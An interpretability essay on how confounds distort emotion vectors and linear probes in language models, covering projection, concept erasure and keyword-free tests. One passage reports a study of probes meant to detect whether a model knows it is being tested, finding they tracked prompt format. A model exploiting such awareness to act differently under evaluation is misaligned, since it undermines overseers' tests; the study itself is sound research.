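This matters most if someone steers with the classifier's weights, since that would add formality to the activations. *The Geometry of Truth* compared steering with the two kinds of direction, on a scale where 1 means that steering makes the model as confident in false statements as it is in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means computed from statements about cities scored 0.77, against 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of the difference of means may depend heavily on the model.

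Neither the difference of means nor logistic regression is consistently the better probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook prose and tested them on the same kind of facts in clinical shorthand. The difference of means beat logistic regression in all four models, by 0.07 AUROC on average. But in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), logistic regression recovered concepts that the difference of means partly missed. I expect logistic regression to do better when the collection contains many crossed cases, such as fear in an office or anger in a hospital, though neither method can make up for a lack of such cases.

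### High accuracy on held-out texts

Researchers usually test a probe on texts they held out from training. This detects a probe that has fitted noise in its training texts, but not one that relies on a confound, because a random split leaves the same confound in both the training and held-out texts.

Ignoring noise, the (1, 3) vector from the skewed collection has an AUROC of 0.96 on new texts from that collection. On a collection with the shares reversed, where most fearful texts take place in offices, its AUROC is 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Testing on held-out texts from the original collection would not reveal this problem, however many texts were used.

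Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar failure in practice. The study concerns probes that supposedly detect whether a language model is being tested. Researchers typically train them on benchmark questions versus ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

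| Prompts | Usual training | Training with formats crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained to separate and almost always wrong on the other two, because it learned the format of the prompts.

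Training on all four kinds fixed this, but the repaired probe isn't necessarily detecting tests, because crossing one confound with the label doesn't remove the others. All the user requests, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of chats, and all the tests came from elsewhere. A probe that recognised the subject matter of those chats would get similar results.

Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker in a dialogue felt, including hidden ones. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on a large set of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect the probe fitted quirks of its training data. Testing on topics absent from training is a stricter check than testing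 on held-out dialogues, but it is also limited when word choice varies with the emotion.

### The random-label control

Another way to check a probe is to train a second one on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and applied it to probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

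A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is artificial. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has just one tag in the control.

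This control may help detect memorising, but it can't detect confounded data. Randomising the labels of emotional texts breaks their link with topic as well as with emotion, so the control probe does badly whether the real probe detected fear or a topic correlated with it, such as hospitals.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The best probe was 97% accurate, and accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels. But a classifier that saw only surface features of the prompts, and no activations, reached about 80%. The best probe is therefore only about 17 points above what surface features explain, though it is about 47 points above the shuffled-label control.

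A better control preserves the confound while removing any other link between the states and their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control because its probes could have predicted success just from a state's position in the model's reasoning. It shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 AUROC in the two models.

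The equivalent control for emotion vectors is to shuffle the emotion labels within each topic. In the 80/20 collection, a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use the topic and would score 0.80. The (1, 3) vector scores 0.96, which beats the control by 0.16, even though the vector points mostly along the topic axis. Passing the control therefore shows that the vector contains something beyond topic, but gives little information about how much topic is still in it. The control also requires the researcher to know about the confound in advance and label it.

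### Token position, baseline and layer

A model produces an activation vector at every token, so the single vector used so far for each text depends on which tokens are read. This choice changes the weights in the additive model. An average over the whole story includes sentences that describe the setting, so it probably gives topic more weight. Reading only the last token avoids this but makes the result sensitive to how the text ends. In *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, activations at the last word of a statement sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

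Using the activation at the final position instead of an average over the text can make a large difference. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) clustered activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GoEmotions comments and compared the clusters with the human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters scored 0.171 at the final position and 0.045 for an average over the comment. However, the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, so the final position is where the model would be preparing its answer. The gap might be smaller for a model that only reads a story.

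The baseline matters as well. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted neutral stories instead of the average over emotions. No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine similarity in any model, and even "happy" and "sad" reached 0.32 in SmolLM2-1.7B. Jeong discusses the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions, but the subtraction itself probably contributes. With $m_0$ for the neutral average and $\bar m$ for the average over emotions,

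$$m_e - m_0 = (m_e - \bar m) + (\bar m - m_0),$$

and the last bracket, which is everything that separates emotional from neutral text, is the same for every emotion. If "happy" and "sad" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), adding a shared part of (0, 2) changes their cosine similarity from −1 to 0.6. Subtracting the average over emotions makes the vectors sum to zero, so they can't all have positive similarities.

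The similarity between emotion vectors also varied by layer. In SmolLM2-1.7B, it averaged 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model and 0.36 halfway through.

How much do such choices matter together? Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, computed the similarities between all pairs of emotions under one recipe, did the same under another, and correlated the two lists. The recipes differed in eight ways:

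- the number of prompts
- the number of samples per prompt
- random or deterministic generation
- the maximum length of the generated text
- the token position
- the layer
- the use of a chat template
- the baseline

The similarities between emotions under one recipe were almost unrelated to those under the other, with a rank correlation of 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. Under a single recipe, however, the correlations between five model families were 0.74 to 0.92.

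I don't think this shows that emotion vectors are arbitrary. Jeong changed all eight choices at once, in only two models, and acknowledges that the experiment can't show which choice matters most. One recipe used ten samples and the other used one, and vectors from single samples may be too noisy to agree even when the same recipe is repeated. Running each recipe twice would show how much agreement was possible. The paper also describes one of the compared pipelines as running at reduced numerical precision in one place and at full precision in another, so a difference in precision may have contributed to the disagreement.

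Hollowell cites these correlations as a reason for matching protocols, and kept every setting that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed. The results were close even though the model was different. PC1 correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude, and PC2 correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.66.

But studies that use the same method also share its confounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for both studies, on the same topics and under the same ban on emotion words. Jeong's models also all read the same passages. If the fearful passages share a setting or a set of words, every model that represents settings and words will place those passages close together. A stronger test would give two models different passages, with different topics for each emotion, and check whether the similarities between emotions still match across the models.

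## Removing unwanted directions from an emotion vector

Researchers who have already extracted an emotion vector can try to subtract a confound from it instead of collecting better texts. The most common method is neutral-text projection. Sofroniew and colleagues used it to clean Claude's emotion vectors because they found that confounds unrelated to emotion could sometimes influence activation along the raw vectors. Unemotional texts differ in topic, length, format and other features, but supposedly not in emotion, so the largest differences among them are unlikely to be emotional.

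### Neutral-text projection step by step

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of unemotional texts and record the activations at the layer the emotion vectors came from.
2. Compute the principal components of these activations, $p_1, p_2, \dots$
3. Keep the first $K$ components, where $K$ is the smallest number that explains half the variance.
4. Subtract from each emotion vector its share along each of these components.

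In symbols, the last step is

$$\tilde v_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k.$$

Each $p_k$ has length 1, so $v_e \cdot p_k$ is how far the emotion vector extends along that component. The cleaned vector is at right angles to all $K$ components, so moving an activation along any of them no longer changes the activation's score.

The main effect is to reduce noise. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the neutral activations along $p_k$, the scores on neutral text have variance

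$$\mathrm{Var}(h \cdot v_e) = \sum_{k} \lambda_k\,(v_e \cdot p_k)^2,$$

with the sum running over all the components. The projection deletes the terms with the largest $\lambda_k$. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' observation that it smoothed out some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their results. Unlike a trained classifier, which discounts high-variance directions gradually, the projection deletes the first $K$ completely and leaves the rest alone.

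Sofroniew and colleagues also report that their qualitative findings hold with the raw vectors, so the projection didn't create those findings. But it also did little to rule out confounds as their explanation. If a confound had produced the findings and the projection had removed it, the findings would have changed. The researchers grant that some confounds probably remain.

### An example with three axes

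Suppose activations have three coordinates, for topic, arousal and emotion, and the raw "fear" vector is (3, 2, 1). Among the neutral texts, topic accounts for 90% of the variance, and arousal and emotion for 5% each. The first principal component is then the topic axis, which alone passes the 50% threshold, so the projection removes only topic.

The result is (0, 2, 1). It has no topic component, but its cosine similarity with the arousal axis has risen from 0.53 to 0.89, so it is now mostly an arousal vector. Real neutral text is likely to cause the same problem, because most of it is low in arousal and so its arousal can't vary much.

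The opposite failure occurs when the neutral texts carry some emotion. Suppose the hospital dialogues have a slightly worried tone, so that the first component mixes topic and emotion, (0.8, 0, 0.6). This example exaggerates the emotion in the component to make the effect easy to see.

| First component of the neutral texts | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
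| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (3, 2, 1) | (0.6, 2, −0.8) |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.48, 0, 0.64) |

In the second row, the emotion coordinate has changed sign, so if two texts have the same topic and arousal, the fearful one now gets the lower score. The third row starts with a perfect emotion vector. Cleaning removes 36% of its squared length and gives it a topic component it didn't have before.

### How much the projection removes

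In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance. Activations in that model have 4,608 coordinates, so it would take about 830 random directions to remove the same share. Emotion vectors therefore overlap heavily with the main directions of neutral text.

This doesn't show what the removed directions encode. Hollowell (2026) suggests in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* that they mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure their content. Cleaning slightly raised the correlations with human ratings in the replication, from 0.68 to 0.72 for valence and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal. When Hollowell instead built the vectors from the model's embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per token, cleaning raised the valence correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered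 the arousal correlation from 0.28 to 0.18. The arousal correlation also fell in all six Gemma 2 models in the later study. Some arousal information may have been in the removed directions, or it may have moved out of the second principal component, the only one compared with arousal ratings.

The effect can be much larger. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions comments in two small Qwen2.5 models, then used 12,810 neutral comments to remove unwanted directions from them. The average AUROC for recognising an emotion in new comments rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one.

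At the layers used in the paper's other experiments, a single component explained over 99% of the neutral variance in both models, so the projection removed only that direction. That direction is unlikely to represent topic. The first token of a text often has an enormous activation, and averaging dilutes this activation less in short comments, so the component may mainly track length. The projection would have left any topic information in the remaining variance almost unchanged. The new comments also came from the same collection as the old ones, so the higher AUROC is not evidence that the vectors contain less topic information.

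Khan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative tweets using only the eight emotion scores. Cleaning the vectors didn't help here. Accuracy went from 88.7% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger one, probably because all eight raw scores contain the same noise, which a trained classifier can cancel by subtracting one score from another. Someone who uses a single emotion vector as a probe can't do this, and so has more to gain from the projection.

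### Thresholds and neutral texts

Most studies copy the 50% threshold, but they use very different neutral texts. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used no threshold and always removed ten components.

| Study | Neutral texts | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | 40 stories | enough for 50% of the variance |
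| Berg and Kaiser | 96 passages | 10 |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | 250 stories | enough for 50% |
| Hollowell | 500 dialogues | enough for 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | 12,810 comments | enough for 50% |

The averages of 40 stories can differ in at most 39 directions, and at most 20 of these are needed to explain half the variance. With so few stories, the components may depend heavily on which stories are in the set.

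Using a fixed number of components treats all models alike, which suits Berg and Kaiser's comparison of steering across seven models. It can also include more components when one dominates. In Khan and colleagues' models, ten components would have included nine beyond the dominant one, and some of those might have encoded topic. But in a model whose variance is spread evenly, ten components may explain much less than half of it. Both rules choose components without checking whether they encode the confound. The 50% threshold is a convention, and a direction just below the cutoff may be the one that encodes the confound.

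The content of the neutral texts probably matters more than their number. Hollowell's dialogues varied in topic because they covered the same 100 premises as the emotional stories, but the recipe had already balanced the premises. The remaining confound is the events that accompany an emotion. Screening the dialogues for emotional content tends to exclude those events, and the projection can't remove a direction along which the neutral texts hardly vary.

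Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, addressed part of this problem by using controls that varied in valence. They compared sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger and disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They took the components from all these controls together, so projecting out those components can remove some of the valence. The cleaned vector still separated pain from the controls in all 25 models. However, sentences describing an injury that caused no pain scored higher than every other kind of control. None of the original controls described an injury, so the projection could not be expected to remove that confound.

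The components to remove can also come from the emotion vectors themselves. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) computed how emotion shifts the activations on different tasks, centred these shifts, and removed their top components on the assumption that they reflect the task. This is risky because the top component of Claude's emotion vectors is valence, so a similar procedure would remove valence first.

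*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested removing a shared direction in a speech model. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise pointed largely the same way, and steering with them gave similar results. Removing the shared direction made anger distinct, but the surprise score when steering toward surprise fell from 0.139 to 0.031. The shared direction apparently contained something necessary for producing surprise.

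### Subtracting a known direction

If we can measure the confound, we can remove it directly. Let $a$ be a direction for arousal. Then

$$\tilde v_e = v_e - \frac{v_e \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\,a$$

is at right angles to it, and the example vector (3, 2, 1) becomes (3, 0, 1). To remove valence as well, we have to remove the whole plane through both directions. If the two aren't at right angles, subtracting them one after the other can put some of the first one back.

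The guarantee is only as good as $a$. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) obtained such directions by asking models to rate emotion words for valence and arousal and fitting a regression from the emotion vectors to the ratings. The fitted directions correlated with the ratings at up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But a direction that predicts arousal well isn't necessarily the right one to subtract. Across a set of texts,

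$$\mathrm{Cov}(h \cdot v,\; A) = v \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(h, A),$$

so the scores are uncorrelated with arousal only if $v$ is at right angles to $\mathrm{Cov}(h, A)$. If arousal has just two values, high and low, this covariance points along the difference of means. The weights of a trained classifier can point elsewhere.

Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example shows how much the choice of direction to project out can matter. The class averages differ by (3, 0), while the best classifier has weights (1, 2). Scores computed with the vector (1, 0) differ by 3 on average between the classes. Projecting the classifier's weights out of this vector gives (0.8, −0.4), and the average scores still differ by 2.4. Projecting out the difference of means instead reduces the gap to zero.

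A second method is to regress the ratings out of the activations before computing any emotion vector. This requires a valence and an arousal rating for every text. We estimate by least squares how the activation changes with each rating, subtract that part,

$$h'(x) = h(x) - V(x)\,b_V - A(x)\,b_A,$$

and then compute the vectors from $h'$. Over the texts used for the fit, the new activations have no linear correlation with either rating. In terms of the additive model, this removes the valence and arousal gaps between emotions, while keeping any part of an emotion's specific contribution that happens to lie along the arousal direction. It may therefore be the better choice for steering. For reading new texts, subtracting the direction is safer, because a vector that still lies partly along arousal will score arousing texts higher.

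Errors in the ratings limit how much the regression can remove. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the arousal ratings, and arousal is the only predictor, the estimated effect of arousal will be about a fifth too small, and about a fifth of the effect will stay in the activations. The regression can also remove too much. If the most arousing texts are mostly about fear, the estimated effect of arousal will include some of what is specific to fear, and the regression will remove that too.

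### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure edits activations so that a linear probe can't recover a given property from them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects its weight direction out of the activations, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance. It needs several rounds because removing one classifier's direction can leave much of the difference in place, as in the two-channel example. Each round also removes anything else the model encodes along that direction.

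LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this in one step. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ the overall average, $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations, and $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

The correction is along the difference of means, and the classifier weights $w$ determine its size. Afterwards both classes have the same average, $\mu$, so no linear probe can do better than one that gives every text the same prediction. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes LEACE as removing all linearly encoded information about a concept while minimising other distortion. The guarantee holds for the texts used to fit LEACE but may not hold for other kinds of text.

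Removing a named confound may also work better than removing principal components. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the source or language of a text from embeddings, vectors that summarise whole documents. In Swiss court summaries, the first principal component separated the German texts from the French ones, and after LEACE the two groups overlapped. Removing principal components instead gave less consistent improvements and substantially worsened performance on a general benchmark. Applying LEACE to emotion vectors would require labelling every story for the confound, which is easy for the premise but harder for arousal.

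Another difficulty, raised by *LIBERTy*, is that erasure assumes a concept can be absent. A patient can lack a symptom, but a person's occupation always has some value, even if that value is "none", and changing one occupation to another isn't the same as removing it. Topic has the same problem. LEACE can give stories about hospitals and offices the same average activation, but that average doesn't correspond to the topic of any actual story.

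### What remains after linear removal

Even a well-chosen direction may not contain all of a confound. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived a valence axis from short stories about nine emotions. The axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.83, but the researchers found that other directions also carried sentiment, and subtracting the axis would leave those in place.

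Removing several directions at once may not be enough either. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) removed the whole space spanned by six emotion vectors from a model that processes images and text. The model's accuracy at recognising emotions in one set of face photographs fell, but only from 99% to 81%. Removing random directions had little effect, so the removed emotion directions clearly mattered.

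LEACE removes all linear traces of a labelled property, but not the nonlinear ones. Suppose half the arousing texts have a value of −1 on some coordinate, the other half have +1, and calm texts have 0. A valence coordinate would look like this if arousal followed the V shape exactly. Both groups average 0, so linear erasure removes nothing, yet squaring the coordinate recovers arousal perfectly. Later layers of a transformer compute nonlinear functions and could use this information. It can also affect a simple alarm based on an emotion vector. With a threshold of 0.5 on this coordinate, the alarm would flag half the arousing texts and none of the calm ones.

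Erasing more than linear information may cause other problems. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that linear LEACE reliably made features harder to learn, but all the methods it tested that also erase quadratic information backfired in some way.

Erasing one direction can change a model's activations only slightly. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to sentiment in BERT, an older language model, and measured the distance between the activations of closely matched sentences before and after erasure. The distance fell by about 3% at layer 3 and 7% at layer 9, compared with less than 1% for random erasure of the same size. Some of the remaining distance must come from the different words in the sentences, so this doesn't show that sentiment survived, but the activations clearly still differ in many ways that a nonlinear probe could use.

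### Removing valence from joy

Removing valence more thoroughly isn't always better, because valence is part of what some emotions mean. Russell's circle places "happy" very close to pure pleasure, so subtracting valence from a "joy" vector removes most of what the circle captures. The remaining vector represents whatever distinguishes joy (perhaps laughter or celebration) from equally pleasant states such as contentment. An unpleasant text could score high on that vector, and steering with it might not make the output happier.

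The remainder is still useful for testing the original vector. If the remainder separates joyful texts from contented ones, the original vector contains more than valence. But the remainder shouldn't keep the label "joy".

### What a study should report

Researchers who clean their vectors should report their main results for both the raw and the cleaned versions. *Reading Between The Lines* reports that, among 23 emotions, its cleaned vectors placed the correct one at an average rank of 3.9, where chance would give 12. This is good evidence that the vectors detect emotion, but we can't tell whether cleaning helped without the raw result. Researchers should also report how many components they removed, what share of the vectors this removed, and the results of removing the same number of random directions. Repeating the cleaning with a fresh sample of neutral texts, as Hollowell did for several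 analyses, shows how much the result depends on the sample.

After removing a confound, a study should measure how well it can still be decoded. Neutral-text projection leaves the activations unchanged, so the test is whether the cleaned vector's scores still separate, for example, arousing from calm texts that express the same emotion. After concept erasure, the test should include a nonlinear probe trained on the edited activations, since a linear one will mostly confirm what the method guarantees. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which used LEACE to remove syntax, also checked whether the edit harmed other abilities. It had the edited model translate single words, a task that doesn't need syntax, and performance fell only slightly.

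The matching check for an emotion vector is whether it can still distinguish neighbouring emotions after cleaning. Suppose cleaning lowers a fear vector's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80 for arousing against calm texts, but from 0.75 to 0.60 for fear against anger. Cleaning has then reduced the vector's ability to detect fear more than its sensitivity to arousal.

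## Does the probe read emotion words?

If a probe for anger gives "I am furious" a high score, the model may represent the speaker's anger or only the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* opens with this ambiguity. Projecting directions found in neutral text out of the probe's vector does little to resolve it, because neutral text contains too few emotion words for those directions to include theirs.

A probe that detects anger words would make different mistakes from one that detects anger. It would miss the anger of a customer who describes, in cold and polite detail, how a company lied to them, and it might respond to "the furious pace of the match".

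A probe could also detect anger by adding up other words that tend to occur around it, such as "slammed", "liar" and "demanded", without using any information about who did what to whom. This is harder to rule out than reliance on emotion words, because deleting "furious" from a text leaves the rest of its vocabulary unchanged.

### Emotional text without emotion words

The most direct test comes from *Whether, Not Which*, by the clinical psychologist Michael Keeman. Keeman wrote 96 vignettes about eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance), using situations and behaviour but no emotion words. One describes a kitchen table with two plates, one untouched, and a man's photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat. Another 96 texts are neutral counterparts on the same topics. For comparison, Keeman took 80 accounts from crowd-enVENT that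 contain emotion words, ten for each emotion.

The study covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Keeman put each text in a prompt that asks for its emotion and trained logistic regression probes on the activations just before the answer.

Without any emotion words to go on, the probes still separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly. The AUROC was 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, and it reached that level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder:

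| Model | Eight-way AUROC, with emotion words | Eight-way AUROC, keyword-free |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Removing the emotion words lowered performance by between 1 and 7%, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The prompt contained two worked examples with emotion words, which might have helped, but leaving them out made almost no difference in the one model where Keeman tried it.

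Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotional content without needing keywords and another that identifies the emotion and partly relies on them. The results are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than choosing between emotional and neutral, so a single, slightly noisy representation could produce the same gap.

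It's also unclear how much of the drop is due to keywords. The crowd-enVENT accounts aren't balanced by topic, so a probe could partly use topic to tell their emotions apart. This would work less well on the vignettes, which spread each emotion over three topics. Adding a sentence like "She was devastated" to the same vignettes would isolate the effect of the keywords.

The probe might also be detecting vividness, since the emotional vignettes may be more vivid than the neutral ones. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts with no emotional content, on topics such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and scored them with the emotional-or-neutral probe from Llama-3.2-1B Instruct. At layer 10, their mean score was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. The emotional vignettes averaged 0.999, but Keeman had trained the probe on them, so this comparison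 makes it look slightly better than it is.

This is good evidence, at least in one small model, that the probe does not respond to vividness. It is much weaker evidence that the probe does not respond to vocabulary. A text about watchmaking mentions no urns or forged signatures, so a probe that had only learned which words occur in distressing situations would also give it a low score.

### Transfer and patching

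If a model represents grief the same way whether or not the text names it, a probe trained on text with emotion words should work on text without them, and vice versa. Keeman tested both directions. Probes trained on the accounts with emotion words had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the keyword-free vignettes. Probes trained on the vignettes did better on the accounts, at 0.92 to 0.96. The gap was about 11 points in the 1B models and 1.5 to 3.5 points in the larger ones.

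Keeman's explanation is that the vignettes yield a purer emotion signal. A more mundane explanation is that the accounts describe situations as well as naming emotions. A probe trained on the vignettes can use the situations described in both collections, while one trained on the accounts has learned to use emotion words that the vignettes lack. In either case, transfer is far above chance, so probes trained on emotion words must also be picking up something else.

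The wording still had a large effect on the activations. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more strongly by collection than by emotion. The exceptions were Llama-3-8B Instruct and the base version of Gemma-2-9B.

Keeman also used activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Each patch replaced the activation just before the answer, and it succeeded if the model's prediction moved toward the emotion of the source text. In the three models with reported results, patches succeeded 75 to 88% of the time between two accounts and 45 to 63% of the time between two keyword-free vignettes.

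Keeman also patched from accounts with emotion words into keyword-free vignettes. At the best layer, 7 of 8 patches succeeded when both texts had the same emotion, and all 17 succeeded when the emotions differed. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the particular emotion from the vignette.

That inference is hard to reconcile with the definition of success. If copying an activation from a rage text into a grief text moves the prediction toward rage, the activation seems to carry information specific to rage. Patches between texts with the same emotion also have less room to succeed, since the model may already give the right answer.

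The sample is too small to show a difference between same-emotion pairs and the rest. One of the 25 patches failed, and a random failure would be in one of the eight same-emotion pairs 32% of the time.

Patching just before the answer is also a problem because the model is by then preparing to name an emotion, especially in the later layers. The patch could transfer the answer "anger" without transferring whatever the model used to recognise anger. The experiment suggests that activations from the two kinds of text are compatible, but it doesn't show whether the model based its answer on emotion words or on the situation.

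Keeman's experiments with switching off single layers are ambiguous for a similar reason. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, removing attention in layer 9 lowered accuracy by 92% on the vignettes and by 53% on the accounts. The small model evidently needs more processing when no emotion word is present. But a model that only collected suggestive words would also need attention to carry the information to the answer position.

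### A baseline without context

Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of about 200 emotion and sentiment words, and nearly all the vignettes contained none of the emotion words. Barenholtz proposes a stricter check, repeating the analysis with static word vectors in place of the model's activations.

Programs such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText compute these vectors once, from which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, so "sharp" has one vector for both a sharp pain and a sharp suit. To represent a story, Barenholtz averages the vectors of its words and ignores their order. If $s(w_i)$ is the vector of the $i$th word and $d$ is an emotion direction, the story's score is

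$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i)\Big)\cdot d \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(s(w_i)\cdot d\big).$$

The right-hand side is an average of fixed scores, one for each word. The method is therefore equivalent to a word list, but GloVe's list has 400,000 entries and its scores come from patterns of word use. Suppose "urn" scores 0.9 for grief, "photo" scores 0.3, and the other eight words of a sentence score 0. The sentence then scores 0.12, although it contains no emotion word and no step of the method infers that somebody died.

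Barenholtz applied this to stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions when told not to name them. Barenholtz computed the directions with the method used for Claude, including the cleaning with neutral dialogues, and held out a quarter of the topics for testing. This gave 188 test stories on 25 topics.

Barenholtz also built a second set of directions from the emotion words alone. The direction for grief, for example, is the static vector of the word "grief" minus the average vector of the other eleven emotion words. No stories went into it. The results on the unseen topics were:

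| Word vectors | AUROC, directions from stories | 12-way accuracy | AUROC, directions from emotion words | 12-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% | 0.75 | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

A method with no access to context or word order picks the right emotion out of twelve in nearly half of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing and 11% for always choosing the most frequent emotion.

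The directions from emotion words beat chance by about three quarters as much as the story directions do in AUROC, and by somewhat more than half as much in accuracy. The ban removed the word "grief" from stories about grief, but those stories are still full of words that often appear near "grief" in other text, so a vector for the word can still be used to identify them.

Stories written under a ban might be unusual, since the writer has to rely on suggestive details. Barenholtz therefore repeated the test on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. Across 27 emotions, the average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.82. Barenholtz then removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained one of the 27 emotion names, a synonym or a related form, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.01.

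The list of removed words had 244 entries and started from the names of the emotions, so the text presumably still contained many other words that signal an emotion, such as "lol" for amusement or swear words for anger. Individual words can therefore still reveal a lot about the emotion after a researcher deletes the names of the emotions.

### Did the keyword-free texts refute keyword-spotting?

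Keeman writes that the results falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis, the view that emotion circuits merely detect lexical features. Whether this is right depends on which lexical features Keeman means.

The vignettes refute the hypothesis that probes detect only the names of emotions and their synonyms. The vignettes contain none of these words, so such a probe would have an AUROC near 0.5 instead of 1. They don't test the broader hypothesis that probes respond to all the vocabulary that accompanies an emotion, because a vignette with "grief" removed still contains related words such as "urn".

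Keeman draws the broader conclusion that emotion detection is "not a byproduct of lexical statistics", based on the check against the word lists. But static vectors could classify Barenholtz's stories, which would presumably also do well on such a check because the filter had removed those that named an emotion.

Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a pain direction from 25 models. An independent review tried to separate their pain sentences from the controls using keyword counts, got an AUROC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the models' success wasn't lexical. Barenholtz then got 0.85 to 0.88 with static vectors on the same sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models, so the words distinguish the two sets much better than the keyword counts suggested.

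Some direct evidence shows that individual words differ between the emotional and neutral vignettes. Keeman ran a general-purpose sentiment scorer based on a word list on *AIPsy-Affect*, a larger collection that includes the original vignettes. The scorer rated the emotional texts as more negative than the neutral ones, partly because of words like "death" and "died". The published test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69.

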